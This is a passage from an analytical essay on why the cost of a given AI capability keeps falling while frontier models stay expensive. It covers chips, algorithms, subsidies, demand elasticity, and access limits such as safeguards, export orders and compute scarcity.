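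The result also depends on using only frontier models. Across all 72 open-weight prices for GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell just 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. Dividing that by the hardware figure gives 0.85, which would mean that algorithms had got slightly worse. Competition would then be by far the largest cause, at 3.1-fold. The frontier sample better reflects what a careful buyer can get, and a model built for speed or for other tasks shouldn't count as evidence that algorithms have stalled. Still, the method ranks the causes in opposite orders on two samples from the same data, so it can't establish which matters most.

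Gundlach and colleagues seem to have made a small error in their hardware figure. They write that costs fall 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But they cite Robi Rahman's 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, whose title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as around 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Correcting this raises the algorithmic contribution only from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold. Accounting for the greater capacity of newer chips changes the split more. If the price of raw computing falls 1.3-fold a year and each unit also supports 1.8 times as much work, as Epoch AI's capacity figures suggest for agents, hardware contributes about 2.3-fold and algorithms only 2-fold. Those capacity figures mostly describe a later period and a heavier kind of work, so they show how far the split could move but don't establish its actual value.

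The estimates also have sampling error. If those for all frontier models and for open-weight models were independent, the 90% interval for competition's effect on GPQA Diamond would run from about 0.4 to 3.4. The two samples share models, so the true interval is probably narrower, but the estimate of 1.15 is still too uncertain to conclude that competition mattered little. Threefold a year is a reasonable central guess for the effect of algorithms, with a wide margin of error. The data more firmly support the weaker claim that chips alone cannot explain the fall, since even the lowest plausible rates for all frontier models (2.4-fold for science and 5.3-fold for mathematics) exceed the 1.43-fold rate attributed to chips.

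Gundlach and colleagues support their threefold estimate by citing Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who attribute a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency to better models, but the two figures match only by coincidence. The 3.1-fold gain took two years, which makes it about 1.8-fold a year. It also reflects an increase in performance, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure the falling cost of a fixed level of performance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define efficiency as accuracy divided by power, and accuracy rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2% of queries for the best small model they tested for 2023 to 71.3% for the best for 2025. Accuracy on this set of queries could rise only another 1.4-fold before reaching 100%.

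### Could investors be paying for it?

If AI companies sell below cost and cover the difference with investors' money, prices could fall without any improvement in technology, then rise again when the money runs out. The best evidence for this objection is in OpenAI's accounts. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and its revenue grew partly because of "aggressive price cuts".

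OpenAI would have had to charge 2.1 times as much to break even at the same volume of sales. Its loss also covers research and the training of future models, but if all of it had subsidized paying customers, and that subsidy had grown from zero within one year, a 13-fold fall in price over that year would have been a 6.2-fold fall without the subsidy.

A steady subsidy keeps prices low but doesn't make them keep falling, so a subsidy can explain a decline only if it grows relative to sales. OpenAI's shrank relative to sales. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the company's reported costs as $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.50 per dollar of revenue, though the quarterly figures include adjustments that the 2025 figure lacks.

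Anthropic's customers together pay more than the cost of the computing they use. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, but that included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year.

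Company totals can hide a loss on a single product, which matters because one cheap model often sets the fixed-performance price. OpenAI could afford to sell its smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, at a loss to win customers, but it may not need to. When fully busy, Wani and colleagues' server could run a model with 397 billion parameters for 14 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI charges 50 cents per million for Luna's output. If Luna costs no more to run than that model, OpenAI would cover its server costs with the machines busy 28% of the time. OpenAI doesn't disclose Luna's size, so this is only a plausibility check.

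Companies further up the supply chain that rent out chips could also be subsidizing prices. Tunguz estimates that these companies earn 28% of the industry's gross profit and that sellers of AI models earn 24%. Both therefore charge more than their direct running costs, but the estimate leaves out chip depreciation, a very large expense. If chip owners have underestimated how quickly their chips lose value, they are charging too little, and someone will eventually bear the loss.

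Energy use provides a check on efficiency gains that doesn't depend on company accounts and isn't affected by investor subsidies. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that correct answers per joule rose 18-fold between their 2023 and 2025 systems, with hardware contributing a factor of 5.9. The chip representing 2023 has a data sheet from March 2019, so the hardware gain reflects more than two years of progress. Subsidies may lower today's prices by a factor of about two, and by more for particular products, but prices have fallen many-fold a year since 2023, and subsidies can account for only a small part of that.

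### How long the fall can continue

Mark-ups offer the least room for further cuts. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Giving up all of it would lower prices 1.8-fold, and could be done only once. At Roodman's average rate, prices fall that much in less than three months.

Some of the engineering gains will run out too. A provider whose batches are already full can't save more by filling them, and a parameter stored in 4 bits can be halved only twice, to a single bit. Mixture-of-experts designs can become sparser, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests a firmer limit for work that depends on recalling facts, where the price can fall only as fast as the cost of running a model of the same size.

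Chips and training methods should keep improving. Developers can also repeat distillation, using each new top model to train the next generation of small ones. But this depends on the top models continuing to improve, because a small model that already matches the larger one gains little from further distillation.

The best evidence of a slowdown comes from older levels of performance. The 1.7-fold yearly fall in the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores is not much more than the 1.43-fold that Gundlach and colleagues allow for hardware. Roodman's rate also slows as a score ages, though only to 4.7-fold after two years. Zhu's index showed no clear fall in early 2026.

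There is little sign of a slowdown for newer levels of performance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per watt rose 2.27-fold between their 2023 and 2024 systems and 2.32-fold between their 2024 and 2025 systems. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* confirms that reasoning ability per parameter kept rising into 2026. OpenAI's autumn price cuts came while computing was scarce. If the top models stopped improving, small ones would probably catch up within a few years, and the yearly fall in price would then gradually slow to the rate that improvements in chips and serving software could deliver.

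## Why the best performance stays expensive

Matching an old record gets cheaper every year, but a model that sets a new record often costs more to run than the previous record holder. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both can happen. Suppose computation becomes 10 times cheaper, but improving the best score by 1% takes 100 times as much computation. The new record then costs 10 times as much as the old one did, while matching the old score costs a tenth of what it did before.

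Real gains are rarely that expensive, but they cost more near the top of a scale. The paper's regression for GPQA Diamond implies that, among models on the cost-performance frontier at the same date, raising the score from 50% to 60% doubled the cost of a run, while raising it from 80% to 90% quadrupled the cost.

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell roughly 5- to 12-fold a year. Even at the low end of both ranges, a new record costs three times what last year's record cost at the time, and last year's score now costs a fifth as much as it did. A buyer who wants the best score would pay 15 times as much as one who accepts last year's best.

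These rates are rough, because the data include only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks. The frontier price can also fall, as it did when GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at less than half the cost per task. It appears to have risen again two months later, when Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead.

The best models also need more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Each Fable agent therefore uses as much hardware as roughly 30 to 60 DeepSeek agents. This difference alone would keep the better model expensive while chips are scarce.

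### Progress at constant cost

If newer models score higher partly because they cost more to run, a chart of scores over time overstates how much better the technology has become at a given price. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose among models on the cost-performance frontier, both with and without holding the cost of the run constant. The table uses their results to show what a score of 50% would become after one year.

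| Benchmark | After a year, cost free to rise | After a year, cost held constant | Share of the gain that remains (logit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 79% | 66% | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% | 81% |
| Mock AIME | 93% | 90% | 85% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, compared with less than a fifth of the progress on software repair and mathematics. The best GPQA Diamond score available under a fixed price limit levelled off. On the AIME, however, a model costing 10 cents to run could match the score of a $1 model from about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming gained more from reinforcement learning, which has a model practise on problems and strengthens whatever worked. This training doesn't directly raise the cost of running the model.

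The regressions show only an association, and the data for SWE-bench Verified are again limited. The GPQA Diamond result also depends on including cheap models. Among the seven record holders alone, holding cost constant made no difference to the pace of progress. Seven models may be too few to separate the effect of spending from that of time, but the finding that spending accounts for half of progress is less certain for the best models than for the frontier as a whole.

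### The premium for a slightly better score

A buyer choosing a model today faces the same trade-off. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 engineering tasks, most of them to design components for chips that process light. The agents wrote code, tested their designs in simulation software and had limited time to improve them. They had to find their own design in 16 tasks and recreate a device from a published paper in the other 10. A score of 0.5 means a design matched a reference level of performance, which for the recreated devices is the published result.

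| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all 26 tasks | 0.474 | 0.397 | 0.395 |
| Score, original designs | 0.510 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Score, recreated devices | 0.417 | 0.347 | 0.399 |
| Tasks passed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model cost per task | about $37 | about $11 | about $5 |
| Model cost per task passed | about $192 | about $57 | about $26 |

Astra cost about seven times as much as Sol and scored 0.079 higher overall, but only 0.018 higher on the recreated devices. A design passes if it is valid and comes within 5% of every performance target. Despite its higher cost, Astra passed five tasks, the same number as Sol.

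Astra may still be worth the price to an engineer who plans to finish the job by hand. It produced a valid design on all 16 open-ended tasks, compared with 14 for Sol, and its designs were better on average. The costs exclude simulation. Including it would narrow the cost ratio between the models if they used similar amounts. Most models attempted each task only once. When Momeni and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times, its overall score varied by only about 0.01, so Astra's lead over the full set is probably not just chance, but the 0.018 gap on ten tasks could easily be.

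Spending more on a weaker model helped only a little. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, received twice as much time and 50% more tests on the open-ended tasks. Its cost per task rose from $1.82 to $3.23 and its score from 0.098 to 0.150, but it still produced no valid design on 10 of the 16 tasks. With a simpler agent program, Sol used 63% fewer tokens on the same tasks, and its score fell only from 0.393 to 0.379. Buyers could therefore avoid some of their spending at the frontier without changing models.

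### Ord's argument that the cost returns with every use

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that high running costs were becoming built into AI progress. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but most of their improvement came from using much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in Ord's example. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but someone has to pay for the longer reasoning every time the model answers.

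Developers could in principle avoid this by training models more instead of letting them reason for longer. Ord argues that this is an inefficient use of computation, citing two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation to answer AIME problems raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in reasoning. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate: a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

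Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord expected the leading companies to reach that point soon and then depend on longer reasoning for further gains from computing power.

METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. The best agents' horizons have grown exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether their costs have grown even faster. He divided an agent's cost for a task at its time horizon by the task's length in hours to get an hourly rate that can be compared with a human wage.

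The rates come from a METR chart that shows how an agent's horizon lengthens as it is allowed to spend more. Each agent has a most economical point, after which extra spending lengthens the horizon less and less. At that point, the rates ran from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The agents cost far more closer to their limits. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and failed half of them. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord compares these performances to Formula 1 racing, which shows what engineers can achieve when they can spend almost any amount.

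Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but it seems weaker than that. The chart covers only a handful of models, and METR estimated the costs of the two most expensive, o3 and GPT-5, from the prices of the older o1. Ord suspects that their true costs were several times lower. The method also treats each task as if the agent had spent its full budget. If an agent with a $20 limit finished a two-hour task for $2, the method would put its rate at $10 an hour instead of $1. The high hourly rates are therefore better evidence of the budget an agent needs for its hardest tasks than of what a typical task costs.

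### Denain's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, responds to the first essay and accepts much of it. Denain agrees that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, doing so is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs, which the buyer pays for at every use.

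Denain's main objection is that each capability gets cheaper after it first appears, because of smaller models, more concise reasoning, and better chips and software. Very roughly, the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

On FrontierMath, for example, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only threefold. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, the bottom of Denain's range.

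That comparison pairs a small model that reasoned at length with a more capable one that reasoned briefly. More training can therefore replace some of the reasoning, even if it is expensive. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found the same trade-off across many models. The more heavily trained models needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million. More heavily trained models will usually cost more per token, as GPT-5.2 did, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens.

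Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on OpenAI charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. Training methods have probably improved since. In one study that Denain cites, a better method produced a gain more than twice as steep from the same increase in reinforcement learning, though at a far smaller scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such training improved mathematics and coding without directly raising running costs, which also supports Denain's view, but neither side has data on how the leading companies train their current models.

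The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score more for the same number of tokens, as Denain would expect. The cost of reaching a given score on the Intelligence Index fell even faster than Denain allowed, by a median of 73-fold a year. But extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period, and on most benchmarks the number of tokens used to reach the top score grew, as Ord would expect of records. Ord also worried more broadly that progress would slow as cheap gains from training ran out, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that its general index of AI capabilities was still rising as fast as before. The index doesn't measure how much of that rise came from longer reasoning.

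Ord and Denain disagree less about prices than their exchange suggests. In his essay on agents, Ord says that buyers would have to wait for costs to come down after a capability first appears, and Denain agrees that the first buyers may pay a lot. They differ over how long the wait matters, which depends on what the buyer needs. A company with a fixed job to do will see its costs fall at Denain's rate, but one that must always have the best model, perhaps because its rivals do, faces a new and possibly higher price with each release.

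A buyer with a fixed budget can get better performance each year but falls further behind the best available. Suppose the best model costs $100 a task this year, which is all the buyer can afford, and the price of the best performance triples every year. If the price of a given capability then falls tenfold a year, next year's best performance, at $300 a task, comes within budget about six months after its release. The following year's, at $900, takes nearly a year. The buyer therefore advances about two-thirds as fast as the best performance. If the price of the best performance rose 18-fold a year, the highest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, the buyer would advance less than half as fast.

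### Cheaper answers and larger bills

A lower price can lead people to buy so much more that their total spending rises. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. In its extreme form, the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource. The paradox is named after the economist who described it for coal in 1865.

Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, purchases grow just enough to keep spending level. After a 13-fold fall in price, spending would drop by 40% if the elasticity were 0.8, rise by 29% if it were 1.1, and rise 13-fold if it were 2.

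Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated this elasticity with data from OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models. Their most credible estimate, which uses daily differences in what competing hosts charged for the same model, is just above 1. Some of the customers a host gains by cutting its price were already buying the same model elsewhere, so the market as a whole probably responds less to price cuts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the scope for a Jevons paradox is limited in the short run.

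The estimate has two limits. Demirer and colleagues could not fully rule out that hosts changed their prices because demand had changed. Daily price changes also can't capture what happens when companies spend a year building new products around cheap AI, and the rebound over that longer period could be much larger.

Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on model access through programming interfaces more than doubled in the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion. With an elasticity near 1, falling prices explain little of that increase. Better models and new customers are more likely causes, since both raise demand even when prices stay the same.

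Buyers have also used falling prices to move up to better models. Over 2025, the average price paid on OpenRouter showed no lasting fall, at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 for output. Meanwhile, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis' index. Still, in December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best scored above 0.7. Programmers used models close to the frontier, so the frontier price matters a great deal for their work. It hardly matters for translation or role-play, where people mostly chose much weaker models.

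OpenAI's own staff show how much AI people may use when someone else pays for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of this use, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth is consistent with OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, which reports that the median researcher's agents produced 56 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

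Falling prices can explain only a small part of that growth. At Roodman's average rate, the cost of a given level of performance would have fallen about 4.5-fold in those seven months, and with an elasticity just above 1, use would have grown about fivefold. The agents had also become more useful. According to OpenAI, they completed an estimated 46% of researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

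OpenAI's actual costs are probably well below $2,400 a day per researcher, because list prices include its mark-up and it runs its own models. Its researchers also do unusual work and presumably don't pay for their tokens, so their usage is a poor guide to what other companies would buy. An outside laboratory that wanted to give each researcher as much AI would have to pay closer to the list price, which comes to $600,000 a year per person over 250 working days.

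## Does a lower price mean wider access?

Few laboratories could spend $600,000 a year on AI for each researcher. But if the same performance costs a small fraction of that a year or two later, poorer laboratories may be able to afford it then. Warnings about misuse rest on similar reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter on hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter warned that organizations had only months to prepare, because AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible.

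Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The price of a given capability keeps falling.
2. Companies sell the capability to anyone who pays.
3. Lack of money was the main barrier to getting hard cognitive work done.
4. There is enough computing capacity to serve everyone.

If all four are true, hard cognitive work becomes available to almost anyone, but three are not enough. For example, a price of one cent does not help someone the seller turns away, or someone who lacks the training to use the answer.

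### From exam questions to a day's work

Prices have clearly fallen, by an average of 13-fold a year according to Roodman. But most of the evidence comes from questions that a model answers in one session, whereas hard cognitive work often takes days.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are in practice. Test designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, rather than models from people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. On Epoch AI's own work, models did better at well-defined tasks such as data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph even though it had many examples of Epoch's chart style to follow.

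Long jobs also magnify small differences between models. Suppose any mistake ruins a 100-step job. A model that gets each step right 99.6% of the time would finish 67% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 98.4% of the time would finish only 20%. On a test of single steps, the two would look almost the same. This calculation is simplified, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but one recent test showed a spread of about this size. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on short questions may therefore be a poor substitute for a full day's work.

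The causes of the price decline, better chips and smaller models, lower the cost of long jobs as well as short questions. On WeirdML, where a model reworks its code over five rounds, the cost of a given score fell about 65-fold a year. AI also seems to be starting to do some real work acceptably. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate tasks from his job, and AI failed all of them. By October, as Hong and colleagues report, Epoch was using AI for part of its chart-making. Once one model can do a job acceptably, a cheaper model will probably be able to do it later.

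Prices therefore probably fall for long tasks too, but only once some model can do them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast they fall each year. Even for software repairs, which take much less time, the MIT estimate is too imprecise to show whether prices fell.

### Capabilities that money does not buy

Companies sell very capable models to the public. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, used the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5. Samaa TV reported that Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. For most purposes, anyone with an account and a means of payment could buy the best performance available.

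But the seller decides what the public version will do. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that prompts to Fable 5 on some topics went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these safeguards caught some harmless requests but acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security researcher, who may touch on a restricted topic in every session, could be affected much more often.

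The next versions kept this split. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model at the same price. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Access to Mythos therefore depends on a buyer's purpose and credentials rather than budget. A hospital's security team may well qualify, but a self-taught researcher with no employer would find it harder to show that their work is legitimate.

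OpenAI placed a similar limit on access to GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities at first.

Some AI capabilities are not for sale at any price. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models to stop customers from using them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

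Governments can also limit access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) adds that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to apply a nationality rule across a shared cloud service. Customers could not regain access by paying more. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed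 at specific AI models.

A lower price does not help people who have no bank card or other payment method that the provider accepts.

Such restrictions may only delay access. By 1 September, Anthropic had put the next version, Fable 5.1, on general sale (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, neither the developer nor a government can easily recall them. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and they agree with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

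That reply is more convincing for a capability than for a particular finding. An open-weight model may eventually be able to search for the same cryptographic weaknesses, but by then the world may have replaced the algorithms that contain them. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving up the switch to replacement algorithms in their own systems to the first half of 2027. A delay of some months can therefore protect people as well as a permanent restriction if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses. For ordinary writing, analysis and programming, however, companies do sell access to nearly anyone who can pay.

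### When money was not the main barrier

Before AI, price kept many people from getting expert help. The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval study cost an average of $361 in an expert's time, while an attempt by GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. Someone who could never have afforded the expert can now at least try the model. The least skilled people also seem keen to use AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million contributions from roughly 160,000 developers, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most.

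The same study found that the productivity gains went to experienced developers, so cheap access seems to have attracted beginners without making them more productive. Its data run to the end of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, so this may have changed since.

In a newer study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined what happens when AI makes one part of a job much cheaper and leaves the rest unchanged. They followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because so many developers were already using AI by the time of the study. The table shows output after a developer adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and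 agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from more than 17-fold in lines of code to 30% in releases. The explanation in the paper is that people still have to review the changes and decide what to ship. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If the two count equally, the finished output Y of a single stage is:

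Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of work coming from AI and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. The exponent follows from the elasticity (1 − 1 ÷ 0.25 = −3). With human effort unchanged, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%, and so does an unlimited supply of free AI. After the first doubling, a further fall in the price of AI adds very little output unless people also get faster at their part of the work.

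More software does not mean more use of it, either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also counted new applications on the Apple, Google Play, Chrome and SourceForge marketplaces. The number has generally risen since mid-2025, though only slightly on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in the first three months after launch has not risen on any of the four, and a growing share of them fails to attract even a modest number of users. The data are not enough to determine whether many of these applications are poor or users have not had time to discover them.

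The study leaves out companies' internal software, and it also misses programs that are never released or listed in a marketplace, such as a stock-keeping program that a shopkeeper has an agent write for one shop. These omissions matter for access because users like the shopkeeper may gain the most from cheap AI. Reviewing could also become less of a bottleneck as models take over more of it. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by a further 20%.

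Two school trials from 2026 help show what people need besides access. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils typically gain in a year. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found only small gains from the teaching website Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar to those from the site alone, and pupils seldom used the tutor.

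Pupils in Sierra Leone may have used the tutor because teachers led the sessions. But the trials also differed in software and in pupils' prior schooling, so they cannot isolate the effect of the teacher. Google was also testing its own tutor. The Tennessee result does show that supplying a tutor is not enough to make pupils use it.

Price still matters, but it matters most to people who already have the other things they need. A trained engineer in a poor country who has time and a problem to solve but no budget gains a lot when a $50 job falls to $4. Someone who cannot tell a good design from a bad one gains much less, because checking the result takes the skill they hoped to buy.

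### Is there enough computing capacity?

Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, which means it doubles about every five and a half months.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, the chips could run. Because production of AI chips depends on the supply of a special kind of fast memory, Li and Bye took projected shipments of that memory from 2025 to 2027, calculated how many top-end Nvidia chips it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run at once. According to Epoch AI, the result is 30 to 170 million agents across the best models, compared with almost 2 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents can work day and night, those on the best models, which are expensive,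 would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

Dividing these totals equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each person 5 to 30 minutes a day with an agent on one of the best models, or about five and a half hours with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If only a fifth of the computing went to paying customers, as Li and Bye conservatively assume when estimating revenue, each share would fall to between 1 and 6 minutes with one of the best models, or a little over an hour with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On these figures, there could soon be enough capacity for everyone to make useful amounts of use of cheap models, but far too little for everyone to use the best ones that much.

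Computing capacity is also very unevenly shared. Epoch AI reports that since 2022, 72% of new AI computing worldwide has gone to the United States, which has 4% of the world's people, and about 10% to China. It estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. A customer in Kenya can send requests to a server in Tennessee, but the server's location determines which government can cut that customer off, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered.

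Laws restrict the chips as well as the models, though imperfectly. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chip smuggling, though the gap does not prove that smuggling occurred.

While demand exceeds supply, some users get access before others. AI companies can serve themselves before their customers. Emberson found that agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling every month, which is several times as fast as the growth in the world's capacity to run agents. Large customers can sign contracts that guarantee capacity, and OpenAI's price tiers let customers pay extra for faster service. People on ordinary subscriptions have less assurance of access. Samaa TV reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned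 to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately, unless it had enough spare capacity to keep including it.

The shortage might turn into a glut. Li and Bye calculate that leading developers' revenues will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold a year. Using a fifth of the projected computing to serve customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. To sell that much capacity for $1 trillion, companies would have to cut prices to between a fifth and two-fifths of today's. Such a glut would help users with little money more than almost anything else in these projections. But it depends on the chips going into service on time, and delays in building data centres could prolong the shortage. New capacity is also unlikely to arrive suddenly. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity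 is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

### Rich users and poor ones

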